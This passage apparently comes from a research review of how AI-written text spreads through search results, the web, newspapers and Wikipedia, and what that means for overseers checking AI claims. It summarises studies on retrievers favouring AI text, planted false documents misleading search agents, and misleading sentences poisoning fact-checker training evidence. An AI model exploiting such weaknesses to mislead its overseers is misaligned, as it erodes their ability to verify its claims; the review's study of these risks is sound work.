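However, the models cited articles they had written more often than those articles' share of the pool would predict, even after the researchers controlled for quality. This matters for oversight because a model that searches the web to check its own claim may lean towards pages it wrote.

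### Whether search systems prefer AI text

In 2024, Sunhao Dai and colleagues reported that search systems built on neural networks tend to rank an AI-written passage above a human-written one with the same meaning. Researchers call this source bias, and *Perplexity Trap* (2025) credits Dai and colleagues with discovering it. The finding suggests that AI documents could crowd out human ones because of how they are written, even when they don't answer the question better.

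In the first round of *Spiral of Silence*, AI text made up 68% to 81% of the top five results on one dataset with three neural systems, compared with 34% with BM25. This seemed to fit a bias toward AI text in neural systems, but Chen and colleagues had generated the AI documents to answer the exact question, so the documents may have deserved their rank. Dai's team had dealt with this problem by having a language model rewrite each human passage without changing its meaning.

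Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, repeated the test on four neural systems and got the same result. All four had been trained on MS MARCO, so they also tested several systems before that training and no longer found a consistent preference for AI text. On a set of scientific claims, a system called Contriever initially gave the human versions a score of 27.7 for the top result and the AI versions 22.7. After training on MS MARCO, the human versions scored 24.0 and the AI versions 31.0.

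*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with similar results, tested 13 systems on 14 collections. Systems trained mainly on examples of relevant passages favoured AI text in nearly every case, while results for the others were mixed. The size of the effect varied a lot between collections.

Huang and Bi's team also suggest that the preference for AI text comes from the training examples. The passages that people had marked as relevant were, on average, more fluent and predictable than the rest, and AI text is fluent and predictable too. A system trained on them can learn to use fluency as a shortcut for judging relevance. The preference shrank when the team balanced the training examples or removed the shortcut after training.

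*Perplexity Trap* attributes the preference for AI text to predictability itself, but Xion and Nejdl dispute this. They measured how predictable each passage was to the search system and found that this agreed with relevance about as often as expected by chance. Whichever account is right, engineers can apparently train the preference into or out of a system.

*How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reviews earlier work in which keyword search showed no consistent preference for AI or human text. In the Naver experiment, synthetic documents still made up 81% of BM25's top ten results, presumably because the writer had stuffed them with the right keywords. AI text can therefore dominate search results without any bias in its favour, as long as somebody writes it to rank well. The manageability view rests partly on the hope that exposure will stay well below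 prevalence. This result weakens that hope, because exposure can exceed prevalence when a ranker uses only the text.

### When the added text is false

Yu and colleagues used bad documents in a second version of their experiment. GPT-5-nano wrote clickbait drafts without seeing the original pages, and a second step swapped in plausible but wrong names and numbers. The judge rated only 38.4% of the results correct.

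These documents made up less than 0.1% of the AI ranker's top ten. They made up 24% of BM25's top ten when they were half of the pool, and 19% when they were two-thirds. Even then, they received at most 0.5% of the citations in the answers. Accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6% with BM25, and from 68.4% to 67.9% with the AI ranker.

This result supports the manageability view less than it appears to, because the bad documents differed from the good synthetic ones in more than accuracy. The good ones combined pages that Google already ranked highly and reused their keywords, while the bad ones started as clickbait. The AI ranker may have rejected the bad documents for their clickbait style rather than their false facts. Yu and colleagues didn't test a carefully written, well-organised article with one wrong date, which would be more worrying for an overseer.

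*Spiral of Silence* includes a harsher test in an appendix. Chen and colleagues replaced the first round of AI answers with documents that models had written to support one particular wrong answer per question. On two of the four datasets, later answers gave the planted answer more often than the correct one. Correct answers recovered slightly over the ten rounds, but the planted errors persisted. BM25 was less affected than the neural systems. Because up to five documents supported the same wrong answer, the test resembles a coordinated attack more than ordinary contamination.

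In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) found that one false article at the top of the first search results for each question lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 65.1% to 18.2%. They generated four fictional worlds, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, so that no model could answer from memory. AI agents then searched these websites to answer 587 questions. In the contaminated condition, each false article was written to mislead on the question being asked.

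The true articles were still there, and several supported the right answer, but the agent rarely kept searching, though it could. The models mostly failed to compare sources and stayed confident in their wrong answers. The models tested were all from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be less likely to trust a single source.

One false article may have done much more damage here than twenty per question did in the Naver experiment because Shah and Ozgur forced their article into first place, whereas Yu's documents had no guaranteed rank. The questions also differed. GPT-5-nano could probably answer many of the MS MARCO questions from its training, but it could not answer questions about the history of a fictional company that way. If this explanation is right, contamination does most harm when a bad page ranks first and the AI learned nothing in training that would contradict it. Both conditions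 hold in data voids and for many of the claims that an overseer would most want to look up.

### Errors that nobody endorses

To test how unendorsed errors spread, Liu chose twelve facts and made a false version of each. One false version moved a 2015 NASA briefing about Mars from Washington, DC, to Houston. Four language models each ran a small writing community. In every round, two AI writers received twelve short texts and wrote an article of about 200 words for a general audience.

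After two rounds, Liu split each community into two branches. In one, the writers' texts included the two articles from the previous round. In the other, outside texts of matched length replaced those articles. The rest of the material was the same.

| Final articles, out of 96 per branch | Outside texts | Returned articles | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain the complete false claim | 85 | 92 | +7.29 (2.08 to 13.54) |
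| Endorse it | 22 | 14 | −8.33 (−22.92 to 6.25) |
| Explicitly reject it | 15 | 18 | +3.12 (−3.12 to 10.42) |

Recirculation made the false claims more common but the writers more cautious about them, though the drop in endorsement may be chance, since its interval includes zero. The evidence for the rise in false claims is stronger, but six of the seven extra articles came from a single model, Kimi, and a second AI annotator counted a rise of five articles instead of seven.

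For the NASA briefing, all eight final articles in the recirculating branch mentioned Houston without endorsing or rejecting it. The next writer can copy the city and leave out the doubt. A fact-checking program that reads short snippets, like the one from Google DeepMind, might read only that "most community posts place the event in Houston" and treat this as support.

Of the eight outside texts that every writer kept receiving in Liu's experiment, six gave the false version and two gave the true one. Three-quarters of the replacement texts were also false. That is why 85 of 96 articles contained the false claim even without recirculation. The experiment compares AI summaries of a mostly false record with more of the same record, so it doesn't show what would happen to one error among mostly accurate sources.

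Liu also tested whether removing the false details from the returned articles would help. For example, Liu changed "place the event in Houston" to "place it in one location" and left the true location untouched. Fewer than half of the articles qualified for such an edit. The edits made no clear difference. Across the twelve facts, 35 of 48 new articles contained the false claim without rejecting it when the details stayed in, and 36 did when Liu removed them. When Liu repeated the test, the count was 36 in both conditions.

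One writer named Houston again even though the edited article no longer did, but it could still find the city in the outside texts. The null result therefore doesn't prove that false details in returned articles are harmless. It suggests that correcting one source achieves little while others still contain the same error.

### What fact-checkers conclude from contaminated evidence

All these experiments measure search results, answers or articles. A better test for oversight would compare a fact-checker's verdicts on the same claims with clean and with contaminated evidence. Few experiments do this, and those that do have serious limits.

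In the closest match, *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Radhika Shah (2026) gave two small language models 190 claims in each of four languages. Nearly all the English claims were false. As clean evidence, the models got an article by a professional fact-checker, without the sentences that gave away the verdict. Shah then damaged the articles in several ways, such as deleting sentences or changing details in the most relevant ones.

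Meta's Llama 3.1 8B correctly refuted 80% of the claims when given clean English evidence. When Shah deleted some of the most relevant sentences, this fell to 56%. When she altered the same proportion instead, it fell further, to 22%, and heavier alterations lowered it to 17%. The pattern was similar in German, where the heavier alterations lowered the figure from 71% to 24%.

These figures don't measure false agreement, though. Shah counted any verdict other than "refuted" as a mistake, including "not enough evidence", which would at least give an overseer a reason to look further. The models also had no other article that could contradict the altered one. Both models were small and already dated, and a frontier model might have detected a problem or answered correctly from its training.

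Contamination can also harm a fact-checking system during training. In *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) added misleading AI-written sentences only to the training evidence, and the system's score on clean evidence fell by up to 46.9% of its original value.

Automated fact-checkers perform poorly with search results even when nobody has tampered with them. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) found that language models were 14 to 22 percentage points more accurate with hand-picked evidence than with documents from a simple automatic search. On a set of climate claims, they were less accurate with the search results than with no evidence. Some of the failures that people blame on contamination might therefore be ordinary search failures.

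The closest experiment with human checkers is in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). Participants checked an AI's answers about three news articles on threatened animals. The researchers had made about 30% of the answers wrong, for example by changing a study's location from Scotland to Canada. Some participants got the full article, others its three most relevant paragraphs, and others an explanation written by AI.

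People given the three paragraphs judged the answers about as well as people given the full article, and did so faster. People given AI explanations were also fast, but they trusted the answers more and missed more of the errors. The same model wrote both the answers and the explanations, and it was instructed to justify each answer, right or wrong. This is an extreme case of checking an AI against its own text, since real web pages aren't usually written to defend a particular chatbot's answer.

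### How far the results carry over to the live web

The simulations can't show whether errors on the live web have a reproduction number above one, because the researchers set the rates themselves. Chen's team, Yu's team and Graphite chose how many AI documents to add and never corrected or deleted any. In the stock model, this means a correction rate of zero, so any amount of copying makes errors multiply. Liu let old articles expire but kept adding the same false claims from outside.

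The artificial webs also made it easier for AI text to rank highly. The researchers generated nearly every added document for the exact question they would later ask, while an AI article on the live web may not match an overseer's question. The rankers saw only text, but commercial search engines can also consider who published it. Axios notes that Google has a policy meant to keep pages designed to manipulate search out of its top results.

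Other features probably make the simulations too optimistic. Yu's team and Graphite started from recent web pages, so some of the "original" evidence may already have been AI-written. If so, they were comparing some contamination with more of it. A simulation with ten pages per question also doesn't represent an obscure topic on which the only page is an AI-written article.

I expect the gap between answer accuracy and the state of the evidence to carry over. In both the Naver experiment and *Spiral of Silence*, accuracy stayed level while AI text took over the search results. A company that runs an AI search tool therefore can't rely on steady accuracy scores as a sign that its sources are healthy. It would have to track where the cited pages come from and, for the questions its system gets wrong, whether a search still returns anything that contradicts the wrong answer.

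## How much of the web, the press and Wikipedia is AI-written

The researchers who built artificial webs chose how much AI text to put in them, but the manageability view's claim that human text still outweighs AI text depends on the amount on the real web. By late 2026, several teams had estimated how much of the text on the web, in newspapers and on Wikipedia was AI-written, and their figures ranged from about 1% to nearly half. The estimates differ mainly because the teams counted different things, such as new pages in one study and all existing pages in another. The software used to detect AI text also makes mistakes, which only some teams corrected for.

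### How to correct a detector's mistakes

Researchers can't ask the owners of millions of pages who wrote them, so they use detectors, which are programs that classify text as human-written or AI-written based on word choice and sentence patterns. A detector flags some pages that people wrote (false positives) and misses some that AI wrote. Its sensitivity is the share of AI-written pages it catches.

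*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Open Pangram, a free detector from Pangram Labs, misses AI text and how often it wrongly flags human text. The detector caught 72% of the AI texts in a large English test set and wrongly flagged 4.5% of English web pages from before 2022. At those rates, if it checked 1,000 pages, 200 of them written by AI, it would catch 144 of the AI pages and wrongly flag 36 of the 800 human ones. It would flag 180 pages in total, or 18%, when the true AI share is 20%.

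A researcher who knows only the number of flags can work backwards. If people had written all 1,000 pages, the detector would flag 45 of them. Each AI page that takes the place of a human page adds 0.72 − 0.045 = 0.675 flags on average. The detector flagged 135 pages more than 45, and 135 / 0.675 = 200. In general:

AI share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

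An uncorrected count can be too high or too low. With these error rates, the two kinds of mistake cancel out when AI has written about 14% of the pages. If AI wrote only 20 of the 1,000 pages, the detector would flag almost 60, nearly three times the true number. If AI wrote 400, the detector would flag only 315.

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses, which vary a lot by type of text. Open Pangram caught 66% to 100% of the English texts that AI had written or edited, depending on the test set. It wrongly flagged 28.5% of older pages that mixed English with another language.

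### About a quarter of the crawlable web

Visokay and colleagues ran the largest study of this kind. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of public web pages, using 71 snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They drew up to 20,000 websites from each snapshot, then picked pages at random within each site. They left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, or about 80 English words. Common Crawl can't reach pages behind logins, so the study covers little social media.

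The team ran Open Pangram on every page. On pages with some English, they also ran Binoculars, which instead measures how predictable a text is to language models. They estimated false positives from snapshots taken before 2022, when the web contained so little AI text that almost every flag had to be a mistake. They estimated sensitivity from test texts whose authorship was known. They then used a statistical model to estimate the error rates and the AI share together, with separate false-positive rates for different languages, page lengths and types of site.

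By the model's estimate, 23.6% of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Across the web as a whole, pages without AI text still outnumber pages with it by about three to one. If the recent pace continued, half of all pages would contain AI text by late 2029.

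The uncertainty is wider than the interval. No page from after 2022 is certain to be free of AI text, so a rise in flagged pages could mean more AI text or more false positives. Visokay and colleagues assume that the detectors' error rates changed once, around the start of 2022, and then stayed the same. When they varied other parts of the model, the estimate stayed between 22.3% and 24.2%. When they assumed that the error rates had never changed, it rose to 27.7%, though that version fitted the data much worse. In a small pilot, they let the false-positive rate drift gradually, and the final estimate ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. They couldn't tell from the data which version was right.

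The estimate depends almost entirely on Open Pangram, because the second detector, Binoculars, did little better than chance on real web pages. In recent snapshots, Binoculars flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged. The team also ran Pangram's paid detector on 20,100 pages from before 2022. It flagged two of them, and none of the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged. This is good evidence that Open Pangram's early flags were mistakes, but it doesn't show how often Open Pangram is wrong about pages from 2026.

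### Less AI text at the centre of the web

The most useful result for oversight is about where AI text appears. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites into tiers by PageRank, a score based on how many other sites link to a site and how important those sites are. The top tier has about 900 sites, including Wikimedia, the Internet Archive, the European Union and Harvard. The bottom tier has 90% of all sites, including small business, club and personal sites that few others link to.

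In August 2026, 11.6% of pages in the top tier contained AI text, compared with 27.5% in the bottom tier, and the share rose at every step between them. Adjusting for differences in language, page length and type of domain hardly changed these figures. The two lowest tiers hold about 70% of the pages and accounted for 79% of the growth in AI text since December 2021. AI text spread faster there, rising by 24 percentage points compared with 16 in the rest of the web.

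Someone who thinks contamination is manageable can point out that the sites other people trust enough to link to have less than half as much AI text as sites with few links, so an overseer who sticks to well-known sources avoids much of it. Someone who thinks errors compound can reply that more than one in ten pages on the well-linked sites already contains AI text, and that obscure questions lead to obscure pages. Data voids are most likely among the sites with few links. The two lowest tiers include a Zurich city council and a French roofing contractor, for example, and for a question about either of them, its own website may be the only source.

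PageRank also allows a rough estimate of exposure, because a site's score equals the share of time that someone clicking links at random would spend there. Since 2019, the top tier has averaged about 30% of that time, with only 4% of the pages. Combining these averages with the AI shares for August 2026 suggests that a random clicker would land on a page with AI text between 16% and 21% of the time, compared with 24% for a page picked at random. Preferring well-linked sites therefore reduces exposure, but not by much. Overseers don't click at random, however, and central sites aren't always reliable. The top tier also includes the website builder Wix and the video site Vimeo.

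Government and university sites have the least AI text, at 5.8% for .gov and 6.1% for .edu, compared with 29.5% for .com. The .gov and .edu endings mostly belong to American institutions, so the figures don't cover most governments and universities elsewhere.

AI text is more common on English pages. Its share was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English, and the gap has been growing. The non-English figure is much less certain because Open Pangram caught only 36% of the AI texts in a non-English test set. Those texts came from AI models from around 2023. Depending on the assumptions about Open Pangram's errors, the estimate for non-English pages ranged from about 13% to 18%.

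### Why another study found 10%

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, puts the AI share of English pages at 10% in July 2026. The other team's figure for English-only pages is more than three times as high, which is surprising because both teams sampled Common Crawl and used Open Pangram.

| Type of site | Bestvater and colleagues, English pages, first half of 2026 | Visokay and colleagues, all languages, August 2026 |
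|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Several choices lower the Pew figure. Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages that the detector flagged, without correcting for AI text it missed. They also didn't require pages to have at least 500 characters, and short pages contain less AI text. In the larger study, the share was 15% for short pages and 30% for long ones.

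The two teams also used different thresholds for counting a page as AI-written. Open Pangram gives each page a score from 0 to 1, and Pew Research Center counted pages scoring 0.2 or higher, a threshold it chose to match Pangram's paid detector. This threshold seems to be the stricter one, because it flagged only about 1% of pages from 2021. A stricter threshold produces fewer false positives but misses more AI text.

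These differences don't seem to explain the whole gap. Visokay and colleagues calculate that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of English pages if they included short pages and skipped the step that isolates a page's main text. They say this range "brackets" Pew's 10%, but the whole range is above 10%. The safest reading is that the studies agree on the trend and on which sites have more AI text, but the AI-written share of English pages could be anywhere from a tenth to a third.

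Even that agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both teams used the same company's detector. Bestvater and colleagues also ran one check that doesn't depend on the detector. They looked at pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and counted stylistic habits typical of AI models. Between 2023 and 2026, em dashes became about twice as frequent and Oxford commas 63% more frequent. People may have picked up some of these habits from chatbots, but the increases are consistent with the detector's results.

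### New pages and newspapers

Studies of newly published text give higher figures, because much of the web is older than ChatGPT. Pew's estimate rises from 10% to 35% when only pages dated after ChatGPT's release are counted. However, only 10% to 15% of pages have a machine-readable date, and those pages may not be typical. Dolezal and colleagues also estimate about 35%, for English pages new to the Internet Archive by mid-2025. Graphite, the company that ran one of the search simulations, estimates that nearly half of newly published English articles are mainly AI-written. According to Visokay and colleagues' summary of its research, that share rose steeply and then stayed roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026.

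The AI-written share of new articles has levelled off, which seems to conflict with Visokay and colleagues' finding that growth across the web as a whole has sped up. If half of all new pages contain AI text, the overall share should keep rising towards a half as new pages replace old ones, but more slowly as it gets closer. One possible explanation is that Graphite counts only articles, while shops, clubs and small firms may have started to use AI later. Owners may also be rewriting old pages with AI, which would raise the overall share without adding new articles.

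Newspapers have less AI text than the web in general. Jenna Russell and colleagues checked 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in summer 2025 and, according to Visokay and colleagues, found signs of AI use in roughly 9%, mostly at small local papers. That is about a quarter of the share among new web pages at the time, which supports the idea that established publishers offer overseers some protection. But a small local paper may be the only independent source for a claim about a town council or a local court case.

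Big newspapers also contain some AI text. Ruberry (2026), in *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram*, credits the detector Pangram with helping to expose AI use at The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal. Russell and colleagues' title describes AI use as "rarely disclosed", so an overseer usually can't avoid AI-written articles by looking for a label.

### Wikipedia

Estimates for Wikipedia vary even more than those for the web, partly because they span a period of rapid change.

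| Pages | Date | Share with signs of AI text |
|---|---|---|
| New English articles | August 2024 | 5% |
| New articles from Wiki Education's programmes | 2022 to 2025 | 6% |
| Existing English articles in certain subjects | January 2025 | about 1% |
| New articles and drafts | late 2025 | about 20% |
| New articles and drafts | early 2026 | 15% to 16% |

The first figure, now mainly of historical interest, comes from Brooks and colleagues, who ran two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, on recently created articles. They set each detector to wrongly flag 1% of articles written before GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. *Wikipedia tightens rules to combat AI generated errors*, which summarises a Washington Post report, reports that 5% of new English pages were flagged. Subtracting the expected false positives leaves about 4%. Brooks and colleagues present their results as lower bounds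 because the detectors also miss some AI text.

The second figure comes from Wiki Education, which trains new editors. According to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, Pangram's detector flagged 178 of the 3,078 new articles from its programmes. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) reports that the organisation's technology chief, Sage Ross, said in a panel discussion that year that the detector had flagged nothing from before ChatGPT's launch. That suggests very few false positives on this kind of text. However, articles written for a course aren't typical of Wikipedia, because beginners write them and experienced editors check them.

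In *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) estimated AI use by counting words rather than using detectors. They asked an OpenAI model to revise some of Wikipedia's best articles and noted which words became more common, such as "crucial" and "additionally". They then looked for the same shift in real articles. Suppose "crucial" appears 100 times per million words in old articles and 300 times after an AI revision. If it now appears 102 times in real articles, that is 1% of the way from 100 to 300, which suggests that AI has revised about 1% of the text. Huang and colleagues combined many such words and subtracted the trend already under way before ChatGPT.

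Researchers tracked tens of thousands of Wikipedia articles in each of eight subjects, including physics, philosophy and sports, and found an AI influence of about 1% in some of them. The estimate depends on which words they choose to measure, and their data end in January 2025. The method also can't identify which articles AI has changed.

The last two figures are Pangram's estimates and include drafts, which often need a volunteer's approval before they become articles. Editors reject many of them, so the AI share of what readers see is probably lower. The fall from 20% could mean that fewer people submit AI text, perhaps because of Wikipedia's stricter rules, or that newer models are harder to detect.

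AI text can be common in new articles but still very rare in the encyclopedia as a whole. If an encyclopedia of 1,000 articles adds 30 a year, and a fifth of the new ones contain AI text, then after a year only 6 articles, or 0.6% of the collection, are affected. Overseers who look up long-established topics will mostly read human text for years to come, but when they look up a recent event or a newly notable person, they rely on the new articles, where the share with AI text is many times higher.

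Estimates also depend on what counts as AI text. The term may cover both an accurate paragraph whose grammar a chatbot fixed and a company history that a chatbot invented. Visokay and colleagues tested detectors on essays that people had written together with AI, and Open Pangram flagged 94% of them while Binoculars flagged 34%. A team that uses Open Pangram therefore mostly measures any use of AI, while a team that uses Binoculars comes closer to measuring text that AI wrote on its own.

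### AI text and AI errors

None of these studies measured how much of the AI text is false. The best evidence of this in the Wikipedia discussions concerns citations. Ross told the panel that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but that matching a particular claim to a particular source "is where AI usually completely breaks down." Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, said that whenever the detector flagged a student's text, he found that the text failed in some way to meet Wikipedia's requirement that sources support what it says.

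A claim can fail that requirement and still be true. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) describes an AI-written passage in the Wikipedia article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*. The passage cited real German and French documents, but they were off topic, and the French one was about a different species. An overseer would have had to open the documents, not just check that they existed, to learn that they didn't support the passage, and even then wouldn't have known whether it was wrong.

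Counts of AI text in articles also miss AI text in the sources that the articles cite. The French news outlet Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated. Wikipedia found more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them, according to LaLIST's *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026). An article that cites one of these sites may be written entirely by a person, in which case no detector would flag it. Some of the references may be harmless, such as those to articles from before a site switched to AI. But the references show that an AI error can enter Wikipedia through a human editor who follows the rules and cites a published source.

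Prevalence is also little guide to which pages overseers consult. A fact-checking program that reads five search results can go wrong if just one or two are bad, whatever the proportion of bad pages across the web.

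## How fast Wikipedia corrects errors

The view that AI contamination is manageable depends on people removing AI errors before others copy them, and researchers have documented this kind of correction best on Wikipedia. When some researchers planted false claims in articles, editors removed some of them within minutes. Another team tracked citations of retracted scientific papers and found that half lasted more than three and a half years. Nobody has published similar timings for AI errors, and the case that contamination is manageable is stronger if they resemble the planted claims than if they resemble the citations.

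### Planted errors

For *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (2008), the philosopher P.D. Magnus added short false statements to Wikipedia articles, most of them about philosophers, and tracked the statements for 48 hours. Editors fixed between a third and a half of the statements in that time, according to Anderson's summary in *48 Hours on Wikipedia* (2008).

The raw data, which Magnus posted in *Fibs in the Wikipedia*, list 36 fibs. Editors removed 15, flagged 3 as doubtful and left the other 18 alone. They removed a claim that Hegel, when drunk, ran naked through a foyer chanting the Lord's Prayer, but not claims that Bertrand Russell had published poems under a pseudonym or that the philosopher Salomon Maimon had died after a duel.

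Anderson gives a median response time of 2 hours and 15 minutes, but this covers only the fibs that editors dealt with. The raw data show that they dealt with 16 fibs in the first nine hours and only 2 of the remaining 20 in the next 39 hours. An error that gets through its first day may therefore last a long time. Just after the 48 hours were up, a vandal added obscene nonsense to the article on David Hume. An editor who came to undo it noticed Magnus's fib about Hume's wrestling and marked it as needing a citation two minutes later.

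Volunteers on "vandal patrol", who check recent changes for mischief, fixed 20% to 25% of the fibs. One of them removed a claim that the philosopher Carl Hempel whittled wood at seminars, then undid Magnus's next two fibs, although Magnus had tried to keep the fibs from being linked to each other. An honest editor who pastes in one wrong sentence from a chatbot leaves no related errors that could lead a patroller to it.

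Wikipedia has changed a lot since 2007, so Magnus ran the test again. *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (2023) reports "surprisingly similar results", though Magnus calls the original methods crude. In a blog post about the repeat, *It took me years to write it* (2023), Magnus compares early fears about Wikipedia with current fears about generative AI and says that the first panic mostly faded without being resolved. Wikipedia's community did change its practices to deal with some of the worries, a point Magnus takes from the computer scientist Jim Hendler, but a chatbot has no community that could do the same.

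Other planted-error tests gave very different results. In an earlier test, the professor Alexander Halavais added false details, such as an Oscar for the Disney film *The Rescuers Down Under*, and volunteers removed all of them within three hours (Route Fifty, *Wikipedia comes clean quick*, 2006). Gregory Kohs put false information into thirty articles, including a claim that Ecuadorian students in three-piece suits lead hiking tours of the Galapagos Islands. The false information lasted for weeks or months in 63% of cases (Durusau, *Most misinformation inserted into Wikipedia may persist*, 2015).

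These tests are small, and the results probably depend on the choice of pages and on how believable the lies were. They all show that editors can be very quick. But they can't show what happens to an error that survives for months, because Magnus stopped counting after two days. To learn that, researchers need to study errors that were added by accident and not corrected for a long time.

### Citations of retracted papers

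Journals formally withdraw, or retract, papers, often because of mistakes or misconduct. Researchers can use retractions to measure correction because the public dates show exactly when a source stopped being reliable. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared a database of retractions with the full edit histories of 900 English Wikipedia pages and found 1,181 cases of a page citing a retracted paper.

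In 336 of these cases, the page mentioned the retraction from the start. The other 845, or 71.6%, needed correcting. Editors had added 608 of them before the retraction and 237 after it, without warning readers. Shi and colleagues suspect that the editors who cited papers after their retraction worked from old PDFs or copied the reference from another paper, and so never saw the publisher's notice. When the team collected its data in October 2024, 278 of the 845 citations, about a third, were still uncorrected.

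To estimate how long such citations last, the team used survival analysis, which counts a citation still uncorrected at the end of the study as having lasted at least that long, instead of leaving it out. The median time to correction was 1,344 days, or 3.68 years. This median accounts for the errors that nobody fixed, unlike the figure of 2 hours and 15 minutes for Magnus's fibs.

Correction speed varied greatly by field of research. The last two columns of the table convert each median into the stock model's terms, assuming that editors correct the same share of errors every month.

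| Field | Median time to correction | Share corrected each month | Average life of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences | 228 days | 9% | 11 months |
| Social sciences | 724 days | 3% | 3 years |
| Health sciences | 1,846 days | 1% | 7 years |
| Life sciences | 2,720 days | 0.8% | 11 years |
| All fields | 1,344 days | 1.6% | 5 years |

Shi and colleagues describe a burst of early corrections followed by a long tail, so the assumption isn't quite right, but the conversion gives a sense of scale. The invented example's correction rate of 10% a month is close to the real figure for the physical sciences but far too high for medicine and biology. If an error lasts five years on average, its reproduction number is above one if people and AI systems copy it more than once in that time. Nobody knows the real copying rate, but once in five years seems low for a claim on a well-read page.

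### What speeds up a correction

Shi and colleagues also looked at which citations editors corrected sooner. The clearest result was for RetractionBot, a program that checks Wikipedia's references against the database of retractions and adds a notice to the reference list. Once the bot had flagged a citation, editors corrected it at 2.34 times the rate of unflagged ones. They corrected citations of free-to-read papers at 1.68 times the rate of citations of paywalled ones. They were also faster to correct citations of papers that people had discussed a lot on Twitter, though this effect faded with time. If the page had described the paper as disputed from the beginning, editors corrected the citation at 1.63 times the rate they otherwise did.

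Editors were slower to correct citations of papers that other scientists had cited often. The effect is modest, with the correction rate about 15% lower for a large increase in citations. Editors may hesitate to remove a famous paper, and its claims may have spread to other places that seem to confirm them.

The number of people who had edited a page made no clear difference to how quickly it was corrected. This doesn't fit well with the idea, which El Louadi borrows from Amy Bruckman, that errors are unlikely to last on popular pages. Magnus's data fit that idea better, since corrections took about twice as long on the less prominent articles. Perhaps crowds notice an implausible claim about a philosopher more readily than a citation to a retracted paper. Shi and colleagues did find faster corrections on pages in more of Wikipedia's subject categories, which specialist volunteers use to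 find pages that need work.

These are correlations, and the bot may have flagged pages that were already easier to fix. Still, the team's explanation is plausible. Editors seem willing to act once they know about a problem, and most of the delay is because nobody has told them. RetractionBot was also out of service for some time. Shi and colleagues cite a June 2024 report of its return, only four months before their data end, so the median for newer retractions could be shorter.

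### A tiny share of all citations

Wikipedia citations to retracted papers are rare, however. In Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*, Laura Kurek, who studies Wikipedia at the University of Michigan, pointed out that Wikipedia cites 1.6 million scientific papers and that less than 0.1% of them are retracted. "Wikipedia eventually gets it right," she said, though she accepted that almost four years is a substantial delay.

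Haohan Shi answered that the exact share, 0.034%, only reflects how rare retractions are in science as a whole, not how well Wikipedia avoids bad papers. The study supports this, finding that Wikipedia cites 2.2% of retracted papers in the health sciences but only 0.64% of unretracted ones. Wikipedia clearly doesn't filter out bad papers, though it may cite them more often because they attract more attention before their retraction.

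Kurek's figure suggests that an overseer who checks a random scientific reference on Wikipedia will almost never find a retracted one. Shi's figure describes what happens to an error once it is there. Shi's is the one to use for AI errors, because we can't assume they will be as rare as retractions. If there are many more errors and correction stays slow, the number of uncorrected errors grows in proportion.

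The study's narrow definition of correction matters more. Shi and colleagues counted a citation as corrected only if an editor removed it or added a warning to the article's main text. They didn't count RetractionBot's notices in the reference list, although the bot flagged 59% of the citations at some point while they needed correction. A reader who looked up the footnote would have seen the warning. The study therefore overstates Wikipedia's delay for overseers who check references. Its estimate is about right for those who read only the text, including a fact-checking program that retrieves a paragraph without its footnotes.

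A retracted citation is also a milder problem than an AI error. About half of the retractions were for reasons like plagiarism or authorship disputes, rather than fraud or unreliable results, and in those cases the claim on Wikipedia may well be true. Retractions are public and a program can look them up, so they are about the easiest kind of hidden error to find. However, an editor who removes a bad citation may leave the claim it supported.

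### Why AI errors look like the slow kind

Editors could spot Magnus's fibs because they were odd biographical details that an anonymous visitor had added without a source. Wikipedia's patrollers have always relied on clues like these. The volunteer newspaper The Signpost (2013) ranked false text by its potential to fool editors, and distinguished text with no reference from text placed under a legitimate reference. It also warned that false information was already getting through on pages that no experienced editor watched.

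Chatbots add legitimate-looking references to what they write. About half of Wiki Education's staff spent a month checking the 178 new articles that the detector Pangram had flagged. According to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, the staff expected to find invented sources, but only 7% of the articles had any. More than two-thirds contained a plausible sentence citing a real, relevant source that didn't contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, this was true of nearly every cited sentence.

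Like citations of retracted papers, these errors can't be seen until somebody opens the source. Staff said that most of the edits they reverted had seemed fine on a quick look. Sage Ross told Wiki Education's panel that editors have traditionally judged contributors by whether they write coherently and seem to know the subject, and that AI "really breaks down those signals".

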